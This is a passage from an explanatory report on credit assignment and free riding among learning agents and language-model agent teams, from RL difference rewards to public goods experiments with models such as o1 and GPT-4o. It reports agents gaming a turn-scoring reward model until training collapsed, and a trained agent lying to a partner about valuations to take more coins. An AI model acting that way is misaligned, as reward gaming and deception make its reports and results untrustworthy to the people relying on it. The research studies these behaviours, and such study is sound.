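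Suppose two robots carry parcels through a narrow corridor. The first has learned the job and delivers 10 parcels per episode while the second stays in its corner. When the untrained second robot enters the corridor, it blocks the first, and the pair delivers only 7. If both were skilled, they would deliver 18. If the total rises linearly with the second robot's skill, that robot needs about 27% of full skill before entering the corridor is better than staying put. Until then, every attempt lowers the reward both robots receive, but if the second robot stops trying, it never gets the practice it needs to improve.

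Agents that learn independently may also be unable to see what their partners are doing. If a robot is standing still when its partner makes a delivery out of sight, it receives the points too and may learn to stand still more often.

### How much of a common reward is an agent's own doing

If 24 agents all receive the sum of their harvests, and those harvests vary independently and by the same amount, each agent's own harvest accounts for 1/24 of the variance in the reward, or about 4%. The other 96% is noise for that agent's learning. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) note in *COSAC* that the variance of a shared learning signal grows in proportion to team size.

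In an earlier example, an agent that learned from its own harvest needed about 32 trials with a new behaviour and 32 without it to detect a gain of two berries. If the agent instead learns from the total of all 24 harvests, the variance is 24 times as large, so it needs about 768 trials of each kind.

That calculation applies to work that increases the agent's own harvest, but the result is reversed for a public good. If planting adds two berries in total and all 24 agents share them equally, the planter's own harvest rises by a twelfth of a berry. An agent that learned from its own harvest would need about 18,400 trials of each kind to detect the benefit of planting, while one that learned from the total harvest would again need 768.

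Under these assumptions, a common reward makes harvesting 24 times harder to learn and planting 24 times easier. This may partly explain why the agents in Radke and colleagues' study cleaned too much and picked too few apples under a common reward. It would also fit the experiment by Xu and colleagues in which only two of seven agents learned to harvest when all seven maximised the group's total. Noise alone is therefore a poor reason to expect agents with a common reward to neglect public goods in particular.

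### Is an idle teammate free riding?

An observer can't tell a lazy agent from a free rider, since in either case one agent works and two receive the reward. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, describe lazy agents as non-cooperative and want to "punish" them. Their example is a hunt in which two of four agents catch the prey and all four receive the reward. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, write that shared rewards can encourage free riding, because an agent that made no difference still gets the reward when the team succeeds.

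However, the idle agent gains nothing by idling. The idle robot receives 10 when it could have received 18, and it saves no cost of its own, because a common reward includes everyone's costs. In the five-player game, by contrast, the player that kept its tokens ended with 26 instead of 20. Pina and colleagues trace laziness to agents that fail to identify whether their actions caused the reward, which is a fault in learning.

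Sunehag's group also found lazy agents under a central controller. This was a single learner that saw both agents' observations and chose both agents' actions, so there was no other learner to leave the work to.

Under a standard training method, a shared reward does not, on average, reinforce idling in an agent whose work has no effect on the team's success. Suppose an agent idles in 90% of rounds, and the team succeeds equally often whether the agent idles or works. Each successful idle round raises the agent's preference for idling by 0.1, and each successful working round lowers it by 0.9. Idle rounds are nine times as common, so the changes cancel out on average. In a short run, chance could still lead the agent to idle almost constantly, after which it would rarely try working, but it would earn no extra reward by doing so.

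Li and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their method subtracts from the team's reward what the team would have received without the agent. As long as the subtracted amount doesn't depend on the agent's latest action, the subtraction can change the noise in learning but not its average direction.

To test whether an agent is idle because of faulty learning or because it lacks an incentive to contribute, researchers can give it exact credit for its own effect. If this removes the idleness without changing which joint policy is best, the agent already had the incentive, and faulty learning caused the idleness.

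### Paying each agent for the difference it makes

The standard form of exact credit is the difference reward. If G is the team's result, agent i receives

Dᵢ = G(all agents' actions) − G(the same actions, with agent i's replaced by a default).

Each agent can be rewarded with the team's reward minus what the team would have received if that agent had taken a default action, such as standing still. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls this difference the "wonderful life utility", after *It's a Wonderful Life*, a film in which a man sees how his town would have fared without him.

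Suppose an agent can help, which adds 2 to the team's result, or wait, which adds nothing. Its partner's harvest is 0 or 10, depending on luck.

| Partner's harvest | Team result if the agent helps | Team result if it waits | Difference reward if it helps | Difference reward if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

An agent that learned from the team's result might help on a bad day and wait on a good one, so it would receive 2 for helping and 10 for waiting. It would need about 50 trials of each action to detect the benefit of helping with the same confidence as before. With the difference reward, one trial of each is enough because the partner's luck appears in both terms and cancels out.

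The agent's incentive still matches the team's, because the subtracted term does not depend on the agent's own action. Changing that action therefore changes Dᵢ by exactly as much as G. If the agent tried to help but hindered its partner and lowered the team's reward by 3 overall, its difference reward would be −3. If its activity had no effect on the team's reward, its difference reward would be 0.

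The match holds for any fixed default, as *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* points out, but some defaults leave more noise than others. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* describes the subtraction as removing the noise of other agents' activity while keeping the signal of the agent's own effect. Sunehag and colleagues considered difference rewards easy to learn from but often impractical, because computing them requires knowing what the team would have earned if the agent had acted differently.

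Even with exact credit, the robot in the corridor would learn to stay put, although it would gain by becoming skilled. Entering lowers deliveries from 10 to 7, so its difference reward is −3 for entering and 0 for staying. If exact credit ends the idleness, a failure of learning caused it, but continued idleness doesn't rule out such a failure. Practice with a temporary bonus, followed by retraining against a frozen partner, would be a better test for this robot.

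A second limitation affects goods that build up over time. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) adds up one-step difference rewards, each calculated in the state that the agents have reached. Suppose an agent gives up one berry to plant a bush, and five steps later its partner eats three extra berries from it. Compared with eating, planting gives the agent a difference reward of −1 on the first step. On the later step its difference reward is 0, because the partner eats the berries whatever the planter does at that moment. The planter's total is −1, although planting gained the team 2 berries. One-step differences can therefore bring back the free-rider problem that the common reward had removed. To avoid this, the comparison has to replace the action and follow the consequences of that replacement to the end.

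Pina and colleagues' rule has a similar weakness. In their hunting game, an agent receives the reward for a capture only if it could see the prey just beforehand. A bystander that saw the prey would get credit, while an agent that had driven the prey towards the others and moved on might get none.

### Learning how to divide the credit

Value decomposition tries to learn each agent's share of the credit when nobody can calculate it. Sunehag and colleagues gave each agent its own estimate of future reward, which depended only on what that agent had seen and done. They trained the sum of the estimates to predict the team's reward:

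Q(all observations and actions) ≈ Q₁(agent 1's own) + Q₂(agent 2's own).

After training, each agent picks the action with its own highest estimate. In a game called Fetch, the pair earned 3 points for picking up an item and 5 for bringing it back. Both agents received the points, but their estimates differed as intended, and one agent's estimate rose when that agent was about to deliver the item. Across seven tasks, with ten runs of each design, agents with value decomposition did much better than independent learners or a central controller.

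Even so, one agent became lazy when the Fetch map had only one corridor and each agent had its own network. Agents that shared a network and were told their roles learned this task perfectly. Sharing probably helps because a skill that one agent learns is immediately available to the other, so the second agent is no longer clumsy when it sets out. But shared networks caused problems in a game where one agent's rewards were ten times as large as the other's.

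The method requires that the actions that look best to the agents individually together form the best joint action, a condition that *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes. A sum of the agents' individual estimates cannot always satisfy this condition. In the penalty game with k = −25, the sum that best fits random play, split evenly between the agents, gives A and C a value of about −3.4 each and B a value of about 2.2. Both agents would therefore choose B and earn 2 instead of 10. A later method, QMIX, combines the individual estimates with a learned nonlinear function, which allows for more kinds of teamwork.

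### Two language models with one answer to find

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found lazy agents in teams of two language models. One agent plans and checks the work and the other carries out the reasoning, taking turns until they submit an answer. Both receive the same reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The researchers expected taking turns to discourage laziness, because an empty reply leaves the partner with less to work from.

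In one example, the pair had to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". The planner did the whole calculation itself, but it accounted for the two Ls and not the two Es, so it got 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoner gave a blank reply and then copied the planner's wrong answer.

To measure laziness, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one message and recorded how much its predictions for the next message changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but the reasoner's influence fell almost to zero during training with the existing method, ReMA. The table shows the pair's scores on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems.

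| Training | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 375 |
| ReMA | 74.4% | 372 |
| ReMA, with a prompt against trivial replies | 75.6% | 378 |
| New method | 78.4% | 392 |

The drop after ordinary training was only three problems, so it could easily be due to chance. The fall in the reasoner's influence is better evidence that one agent had stopped contributing.

The two agents were the same network with different instructions, so the reasoner could not benefit at the planner's expense by saving effort. Its behavior is therefore hard to call free riding. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute it to the training objective, which divides the learning signal from each exchange by its number of turns. If two exchanges both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in four, each reply in the short exchange gets a weight of one half and each reply in the long one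 gets a quarter. Other things being equal, training strengthens the replies in the short exchange twice as much. Blank replies and copied answers tend to occur in short exchanges. In the first 20 training steps, exchanges with such replies were consistently shorter than the rest.

This explanation is only partly convincing. The same division should weaken the replies in a short exchange twice as much when the answer is wrong. The paper states that training penalises short failures less, but this does not follow from its formula. If short and long exchanges succeeded equally often, the two effects would cancel. The division favours short exchanges only if they succeed more often than the average attempt at the same problem.

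The new method removes the division by turns, adds a small bonus for messages that influence what comes next, and lets the reasoner discard its earlier work and start again. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, the full method solved 25. It solved 22 with the division kept, and 21 with the division removed but no bonus for influence, so removing the division was not enough by itself. The experiment is not a clean test of exact credit, however, because the bonus, unlike a difference reward, can also reward influence that doesn't help the team.

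Rewarding individual turns can destabilize training. When Zhang and colleagues had another model score each turn, training collapsed after about 30 steps, apparently because the agents had learned to get high scores from that model instead of doing the task well.

A single model trained alone also beat the ReMA pair, averaging 55.1% to the pair's 52.0% over seven sets of problems. The new method raised the pair's average to 58.4%. With a larger model, however, the single agent remained slightly ahead on MATH500, by 80.6% to 80.4%, so having a second agent that does more work is not always an advantage.

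### Credit methods from 2026

Li and colleagues studied pairs in which a Thinker writes out some reasoning and a Solver gives the final answer. They rewarded the Thinker for the difference between the pair's result and what the Solver achieved alone. Across four models, this raised MATH500 scores by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points over a shared reward. But on AMC23, one of the models scored 45.0%, compared with 57.5% under a shared reward. With another training algorithm and a different model, the MATH500 score was 84.4%, compared with 87.0% under a shared reward. Li and colleagues note that in some pairs the Solver does better alone, so the pair's result would improve if the Thinker wrote nothing.

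*Who Deserves the Reward?* goes further than removing one agent at a time.

This 2026 paper uses Shapley values, which average an agent's contribution over the groups of teammates it could have joined. It reports average improvements of about 24% over single agents and 14% over other multi-agent methods.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Trace Is the State* that deleting an agent measures the value of its presence, whereas training needs the value of a particular message. Their method, C3, returns to one point in the conversation, substitutes a different message, lets the remaining agents finish and compares the final rewards. This comparison includes delayed effects, which one-step differences miss. To restart from any message, the researchers need a record of everything that later agents can read. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through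 Orchestration Traces*, surveyed 84 works and found no other that explicitly estimates credit for single messages in this way.

With four reruns per message, C3's ranking of alternative messages had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference ranking that took more computation. The correlation for a learned value estimate was only 0.29. Averaged over five training runs per method, a pair of agents solved 82.8% of MATH500 when trained with C3 and 74.5% when trained with a shared reward. On GSM8K, an easier set of problems, both methods scored 93.4%. Chen and colleagues report accuracy but not how much each agent contributed, so the gain on MATH500 does not establish that C3 made an idle agent work.

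Credit is harder to assign in longer chains of agents. When Chen and colleagues split the reruns for a message into two halves, the rankings from the two halves had a correlation of 0.64 for a two-agent chain but only 0.01 for the first message in a chain of ten. They found that this was mainly because the first agent's alternative messages led to almost the same results, so an agent in that position would look idle under any credit method.

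COSAC, the method of Deshmukh and colleagues, avoids the extra reward evaluations by estimating what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. It makes these estimates with a simple model of the team's reward, fitted to a batch of ordinary runs. The researchers first tested COSAC in an artificial game where agents act in order and each sees the earlier choices. The table shows average regret, a measure of the reward lost during learning, so lower is better. All methods had the same budget of reward evaluations.

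| Agents | Shared reward | C3 | COSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.244 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.116 | 0.255 | 0.115 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.273 | 0.102 |

The shared reward worked best with two agents, and COSAC had a clear advantage only in larger teams. C3 did worst because its reruns used up much of the budget. Performance with the shared reward fell surprisingly little as the team grew. In a related test with 16 agents, the shared reward produced credit estimates with 30 times the error of COSAC's, so large errors in credit need not cause equally large losses in learning.

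COSAC's basic model adds up one term per agent, so it can fail when the value of one agent's action depends on another's. In a game that rewarded two agents for both choosing odd or both choosing even numbers, the basic model had a regret of 0.144, worse than the 0.104 with a shared reward. Adding terms for pairs of actions reduced the regret to 0.084.

Deshmukh and colleagues also trained teams of four small language models. On ten science questions, COSAC reduced regret by 17% compared with the best alternative when agents were rewarded for agreeing on the correct answer. When the reward depended on how many agents were correct, training with the shared reward ended slightly higher, at 0.922 compared with 0.903.

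COSAC reduced regret by 61% compared with a shared reward on ten programming tasks, where the agents planned, wrote, reviewed and finalised a program. One task produced 81% of the average gain, and without that task the reduction was 24%. The two methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 paired runs, so better credit assignment mostly helped these teams learn faster.

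## Free riding among language-model agents

The agents in the berry field started with no skills and learned everything from their own rewards. A language model starts with many skills because its developers have trained it to predict text and, in most cases, then used reinforcement learning to improve it at tasks such as solving math problems and writing code. In most tests of free riding, its weights stay fixed, so it adapts only through its context, the text it receives before each decision. This text may include the rules, a record of earlier rounds and notes the model wrote to itself.

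In these tests, an agent's reward is just a score that the prompt describes, and the agent is not trained on it. A language model may therefore contribute because of habits from its earlier training, even if the stated payoffs favor holding back. It can also free ride in the first round, without learning by trial and error that doing so raises its score.

### Teams that clean less as they learn the game

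OpenSocialJax, which Guo and colleagues released in October 2026, includes a harder version of the river-cleaning game. Agents must find out which tools work by picking up pairs of basic tools and firing at the waste. Only seven of the 16 possible pairs do anything, and the darkest waste must be lightened twice before an agent can clear it. The map and the tools stay the same for five trials of up to 400 steps each. Agents cannot talk to one another or see one another's scores. Between trials, they keep a record of what their tools did, short summaries, and their own list of lessons.

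Guo and colleagues tested eight models, each in teams of five copies, on three combinations of map and tools. They measured how widely a team shared the work by the effective number of cleaners,

1/Σsᵢ²,

where sᵢ is agent i's share of the waste tiles that the team cleared. The number is 5 if all five agents clear equally many and 1 if a single agent clears everything. If the shares are 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0%, the squares add up to 0.30 and the effective number is 3.3, although four agents did some cleaning.

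The number fell across trials for every model except the small Qwen3.5-4B, which was still learning to use the tools. Some agents wrote down why they had stopped cleaning. In one team of GPT-6-Luna agents, an agent ate 39 apples in the second trial without entering the river, and concluded that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting". A teammate cleared 49 tiles in that trial and ate nothing.

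Agents could easily overestimate how much they had gained by not cleaning. A GPT-6-Sol agent ate 12 apples in the first trial and 44 in the second, and credited the improvement to harvesting while others cleaned. But by then GPT-6-Sol teams also knew how to use their tools. They cleared their first tile after about 11 steps in the later trials, compared with 58 in the first, so apples appeared much earlier for everyone.

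To separate free riding from specialization, Guo and colleagues compared each team's total cleaning in the second and fifth trials.

| Model | Total cleaning | Team's return | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Gemma 4 31B | Stayed high | Held or rose | Specialization |
| GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Fell noticeably | Fell | Free riding |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Fell slightly | Fell | Unclear |

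Poor tool use might explain part of the decline for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which spent 3.4 steps making tools for every tile it cleared or lightened. It doesn't explain the decline for GPT-6-Sol, which spent 1.4 steps per tile, the fewest of any model.

One weakness of the effective number of cleaners is that it counts cleared tiles but apparently ignores lightened ones. In one GPT-6-Sol team, an agent saw one teammate clear 12 tiles, a second lighten 11 and a third lighten four. The team had one effective cleaner if only cleared tiles are counted, but 2.6 if all 27 changes are.

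A drop in total cleaning also does not prove that each idle agent gained by being idle. Guo and colleagues instructed some GPT-6-Luna agents to care about the group and others to care only about their own score. A self-interested agent did best when the other four cared about the group. But an agent that was alone in caring about the group earned more than agents in a team where none did, so the game resembles chicken. When nobody else is cleaning, an idle agent would probably gain by starting, and some of the drop may come from agents wrongly expecting a teammate to clean.

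The GPT-6-Sol agent that had watched its teammates divide the work ran into this problem. Its plan for the third trial was to "Let them clean while I harvest". At step 116 it found all four teammates in the orchard and no apples, then set off for the river.

### One cleaner among four other models

Guo and colleagues also formed mixed teams, in which Claude Opus 5.5 played with one agent each from Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GPT-6-Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash. Claude did a growing share of the cleaning, while the DeepSeek and Qwen agents almost stopped. The mixed team ate more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. The models that cleaned least gained the most, while Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself.

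Claude's agent noticed the imbalance, writing "D never cleans" about one teammate, but kept cleaning. This may have been the best Claude could do for itself, even though it looks like altruism, because the apples might have disappeared if it had stopped. Claude did worse than it would have on a team of five Claudes, but cleaning less would not have given it those teammates.

The behavior of Claude's agent in a second environment, OpenHarvest, fits this more self-interested explanation. Eaten apples there grow back only while others still hang nearby, so agents contribute by leaving some on the trees. One restrained agent cannot save a patch that four others are stripping. Claude's agent wrote that "Apples held back mostly go to others" and stopped leaving apples to regrow, though it had contributed in the first environment, where one agent could keep the public good going.

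All-Claude teams kept their orchards alive longest, but no team of any model kept its orchard alive for a whole trial. The Claude agents in these teams also became less restrained, and from the third trial on, almost all of them concluded that holding back did not benefit them.

### Does training in reasoning cause free riding?

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that these models tend to become free riders. In their experiment, seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent receives 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a pot, which is then multiplied by 1.6. If all seven share a pot, an agent gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes.

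The agents first choose between two groups with separate pots. Members can pay to reward or punish one another in only one of the groups. The table shows averages over five runs, except for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran only once because of the cost.

| Model | Trained for reasoning? | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributions of five or less | Choices of the group with sanctions |
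|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

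Every reasoning model contributed less on average than every non-reasoning model. The o1-mini agents ended with 39.8 tokens per round, slightly less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed, punished or rewarded.

The pattern is clear, but the table doesn't show that reasoning caused it. If more reasoning meant more free riding, o3-mini's average contribution should have fallen as reasoning effort increased, but it rose. The models also chose different groups, and the o1-mini agents spent most rounds where nobody could punish them, so their low contributions partly reflect that choice. The other models were reasoning too, since the prompts asked every model to explain its decisions. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) points out that reasoning models also differ from earlier ones in training data, size and safety training.

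Comparisons within a model family remove some of these differences. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) used a one-round game in which four players can each contribute to a pot that is then doubled. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 when it first went through 15 steps of reasoning. The weights were the same in both conditions, so reasoning at length was enough to change its answer. However, GPT-4o generated the steps itself, and in one example the last step included ensuring its self-interest. Such a step gives the model a goal as well as helping it reason.

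| Without reasoning | Contributions in 100 trials | With reasoning | Contributions in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | o1 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | Same model with extended thinking | 93 |

All four families contributed less with reasoning, but the drop ranged from six trials to 98. Keeping the money maximizes a player's own payoff in a one-round game, so these models may simply have become better at finding that choice. A ten-round version gives stronger evidence of harm. Groups of four o1 agents ended with 740 points on average, compared with 3,932 for groups of four GPT-4o agents. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, whose contributions then fell.

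Later models fit the general claim less well. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on ten cooperation games, three of which were public goods games. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at almost the same rate with and without extended thinking (39.3% in one condition and 39.8% in the other). Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without extended thinking and 26.5% with it. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its reasoning ability was.

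Affonso's overall range, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, is harder to interpret. The smaller models played one another as well as fixed strategies, while the nine larger ones played only fixed strategies and only once per pairing. Different opponents may account for part of the range.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) also points to differences between models. Agents in its experiments lost nothing by helping teammates, yet 39.3% of the private reasoning texts from OpenAI's o3 involved withholding help or bargaining with it, compared with none from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is also a reasoning model. Since o3 saved nothing by withholding help, this was a mistake about the game and not free riding.

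*The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that cooperation falls when agents see a longer history of play, and falls further when they reason explicitly. But for each model, its main comparison uses the game in which reasoning reduced cooperation the most, which exaggerates the typical effect.

Reasoning made several models from 2024 and early 2025 contribute less, sometimes drastically less, but it does not seem to be a general cause of free riding.

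### How much depends on the prompt

The OpenSocialJax prompt for each agent includes the line "Only the apples YOU eat count for you", so an agent that leaves the cleaning to others is roughly following its instructions. The experiment shows how models behave when each is supposed to maximize its own score. They might behave differently if a user gave all five a joint task.

Wording can matter even when the payoffs stay the same. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues described their game as a community project, the share of o1-mini's contributions that were five tokens or less dropped from 69% to 46%. They consider the behavior essentially unchanged, because o1-mini still contributed much less than Llama. But they tested the new wording in only one run, and single runs with other changes to the game ranged from 51% to 90%, so it is hard to say how much of the drop came from the wording.

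Contributions can also depend on what agents know about the other players and whether they can communicate. The agents in OpenSocialJax did not know that their teammates were copies of the same model. In the public goods game of *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), only Gemini contributed at high rates, and only after learning that the other players were at least 60% similar to it. Reasoning models in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) did not cooperate until they could exchange messages, and then coordinated perfectly.

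Some models seem to contribute out of habit more than in response to the payoffs. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) used a game in which a group has to reach a savings target or risk a loss. For four of its five models, the size of the risk and its interaction with the type of partner explained at most 5% of the variation in contributions. Qwen3-235B, playing with five partners that paid their fair share, contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. In almost every game, the group missed the target by exactly the amount of that missing payment. If the risk was high, Qwen would have gained by paying, so its failure to pay was probably an error and not successful free riding.

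Guo and colleagues ran only three episodes per model, and the five trials within an episode are not independent, which limits what one can conclude about a particular model. The number of cleaners fell for seven of the eight models, which is better evidence. If rises and falls were equally likely, the number would fall for at least seven models only 3.5% of the time. This figure overstates the strength of the evidence, because all eight models faced the same three combinations of map and tools.

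### When training continues on each agent's own reward

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* used reinforcement learning to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in three two-player social dilemmas, with each agent maximizing its own reward. All of the models ended up playing greedily. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels for the actions, every model was more cooperative at first but lost that cooperation during training.

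Another of the games, Trust-and-Split, shows how much agents can lose this way. Two agents divide ten coins, each worth 10 points to one agent and 1 point to the other. They can exchange messages to find out who values the coins more. If both ask for all ten, they get five each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, or 27.5 on average. If the agent that values the coins less asks for none, it gives up 5 points and its partner gains 50. Over many rounds of this, both would average 50 points.

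Agents that learned from their own rewards averaged 27.5. They honestly revealed how they valued the coins but then asked for all of them. Agents that learned from the sum of both rewards averaged 49.9. The common reward removed their incentive to be greedy with each other, but it did not teach them to protect themselves from greedy partners. In those pairings, the cooperative agent averaged 17.5 and the greedy one 50.6.

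The researchers then tried Advantage Alignment, which makes an agent more likely to take actions that benefit its partner when its own recent results have been better than expected, and less likely when they have been worse. Agents trained this way averaged 41.6 with each other and 26.2 against greedy partners, which got 30.0. When the researchers froze one of these agents and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to cooperate, so cooperation was the more rewarding strategy against that partner. Against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a new agent learned to take more than its share, sometimes by lying about who valued the coins more.

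The method is not yet dependable, since two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, broke down. None of the games has more than two players, and none involves a public good, so the experiments provide only indirect evidence about larger groups. They suggest that a model's initial willingness to contribute may not survive further training on its own reward.

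### Groups of up to 256

Using a language model to choose every move takes a lot of computation in large groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead had three models describe strategies in words and then turn them into programs. For each game, every model wrote 512 strategies from "Collective" prompts, such as instructions to be altruistic, and 512 from "Selfish" prompts. The programs then played 20 rounds in groups of 4 to 256, receiving only the number of players who had contributed in the previous round.

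Selfish prompts did not always lead to free riding. In the public goods game, groups that used only Gemini's Selfish strategies still did fairly well, because many of those strategies contributed until near the end. Groups made up mostly of GPT-5.4 Mini's Selfish strategies contributed almost nothing. Collective prompts could lead to wasted contributions. In a game where half the group had to contribute and further contributions achieved nothing, groups did best when only about half of the strategies were Collective.

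Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could copy another user's model and prompt type, and were more likely to do so if that user earned more. In groups of four, 40% of users ended up with Collective prompts, and the public goods game produced 65% of the possible gain. In groups of 64, only 11% did, and the game produced 4% of the possible gain.

They suggest that small groups protect cooperation because some consist entirely of cooperators, who earn a lot and so get copied by others. If half the users have Collective prompts, about one in 16 groups of four is entirely Collective, while a group of 64 almost never is.

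But the multiplier was 2 at every group size, so each unit contributed returned 0.5 to its giver in a group of four and 0.03 in a group of 64. Raising the multiplier to 32 in groups of 64 would keep the return at 0.5 and show how much the number of agents matters by itself.

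## Reward transfers, contracts and punishment as remedies

Designers often cannot make a public good more productive, but they can change what an agent gains by contributing or loses by holding back. In the example with 24 agents, each agent gains 1 − G/100 from another unit, and the agent that supplies it gives up 0.42, so the agents stop contributing at G = 58. At G = 80, another unit would bring each agent 0.20, or 4.80 in total, but its supplier would lose 0.22 overall. The table shows how three remedies change the stopping rule.

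| Remedy | An agent supplies another unit when | What this takes at G = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| None | m(G) > c | Impossible, since 0.20 is less than 0.42 |
| Each agent keeps a share s of its reward and gives the rest to the others | m(G) > s × c | s below 0.48 |
| The others pay p for each unit | m(G) + p > c | p above 0.22 |
| The others impose an expected penalty f for holding back | m(G) + f > c | f above 0.22 |

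### Keeping only part of one's own reward

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* studies agents that commit in advance to exchange a fixed share of everything they earn. Each agent keeps a share s and divides the rest equally among the other N − 1, so it ends with

R′ᵢ = s × Rᵢ + (1 − s)/(N − 1) × (the other agents' rewards added together).

If a new unit benefits everyone equally, the exchange leaves the supplier's benefit unchanged, because it receives as much from the others as it gives away. But the supplier bears only the share s of the unit's cost. With s = 0.5, the 24 agents would stop at G = 79 instead of 58. With s = 1/24, they would share a common reward and stop at about 98, the best level for the group.

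The self-interest level is the largest share of its reward an agent can keep while still doing better by cooperating, whatever the others do. In the five-player token game it is 0.4, equivalent to the earlier threshold of λ = 0.75. The higher the level, the less reward agents need to exchange. If the benefit of a good levels off, a partial exchange may bring only partial cooperation. Suppose five agents contribute to a fund that triples the first half of each agent's contribution but multiplies the second half by only 1.5. Agents contribute the first half if they keep less than 60% of their reward, and everything only if they keep less than 30%.

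Nobody can calculate the level directly for a complicated Markov game, so the researchers estimated it by training agents in three Melting Pot environments. They started with one agent and added others until the group was complete. They then lowered s in steps, training for 18 million environment steps at each stage, and repeated the procedure five times. This is a demanding test because the agents had first learned to play selfishly, and the exchange had to change that behavior. The estimate is the largest s at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best they measured.

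| Environment | Agents | Estimated self-interest level | Group's total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest (agents must leave apples to regrow) | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 | 295 at s = 0.33, 540 at s = 0.29 |
| Clean Up (agents must clean a river) | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 | 4,173 at s = 0.29, 4,613 at s = 0.25 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | None, because it is not a social dilemma | Slightly lower as s fell |

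At s = 0.25, each of seven agents gives an eighth of its reward to each of the others, so an agent gains twice as much from an apple it eats as from one that another agent eats. The difference between the first two environments is less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers counted a result as worse if its p-value was below 0.1, and the p-value for Clean Up at s = 0.29 was 0.06. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, both environments would have had the same estimate.

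In one recorded run of Clean Up, before the reward exchange, three agents cleaned at the start, left when apples appeared, and came back only after pollution had stopped the apples from growing. After the exchange, one of the three cleaned full time. It ate no apples itself, and its only reward was a share of what the others earned from theirs.

In Externality Mushrooms, even a self-interested agent does better by eating green mushrooms, so the game only resembles a public goods problem. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2 divided among all the agents. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits later when others eat them too. Agents that trained in the full group from the start ate almost only red mushrooms and earned little because they failed to learn this, not because they were free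 riding. Adding agents one at a time during training solved the learning problem without any exchange of rewards.

The estimates also partly reflect how well the agents learn. When the researchers trained new groups to check their results, agents that kept the estimated proportion of their own reward earned more than agents with a common reward, although a common reward gives at least as strong an incentive to cooperate. The researchers suspect that agents learn the value of their actions more easily when they keep more of their own reward. Difference rewards address the same learning problem. Groups whose members had first trained alone also learned to cooperate when they kept slightly more than the estimated proportion, though more slowly. Preventing free riding may therefore take less sharing than reversing it.

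The main weakness of reward exchange is that each agent gains by breaking the agreement, so somebody has to enforce it. Suppose the five players of the token game each promise to keep 30% of what they earn and give the rest to the others. If all of them honour the promise, they all contribute and end with 20 each. A player that gives nothing to the others but still collects from them would also keep its tokens instead of contributing them. It would end with 37.2, and the other four with 13.2 each.

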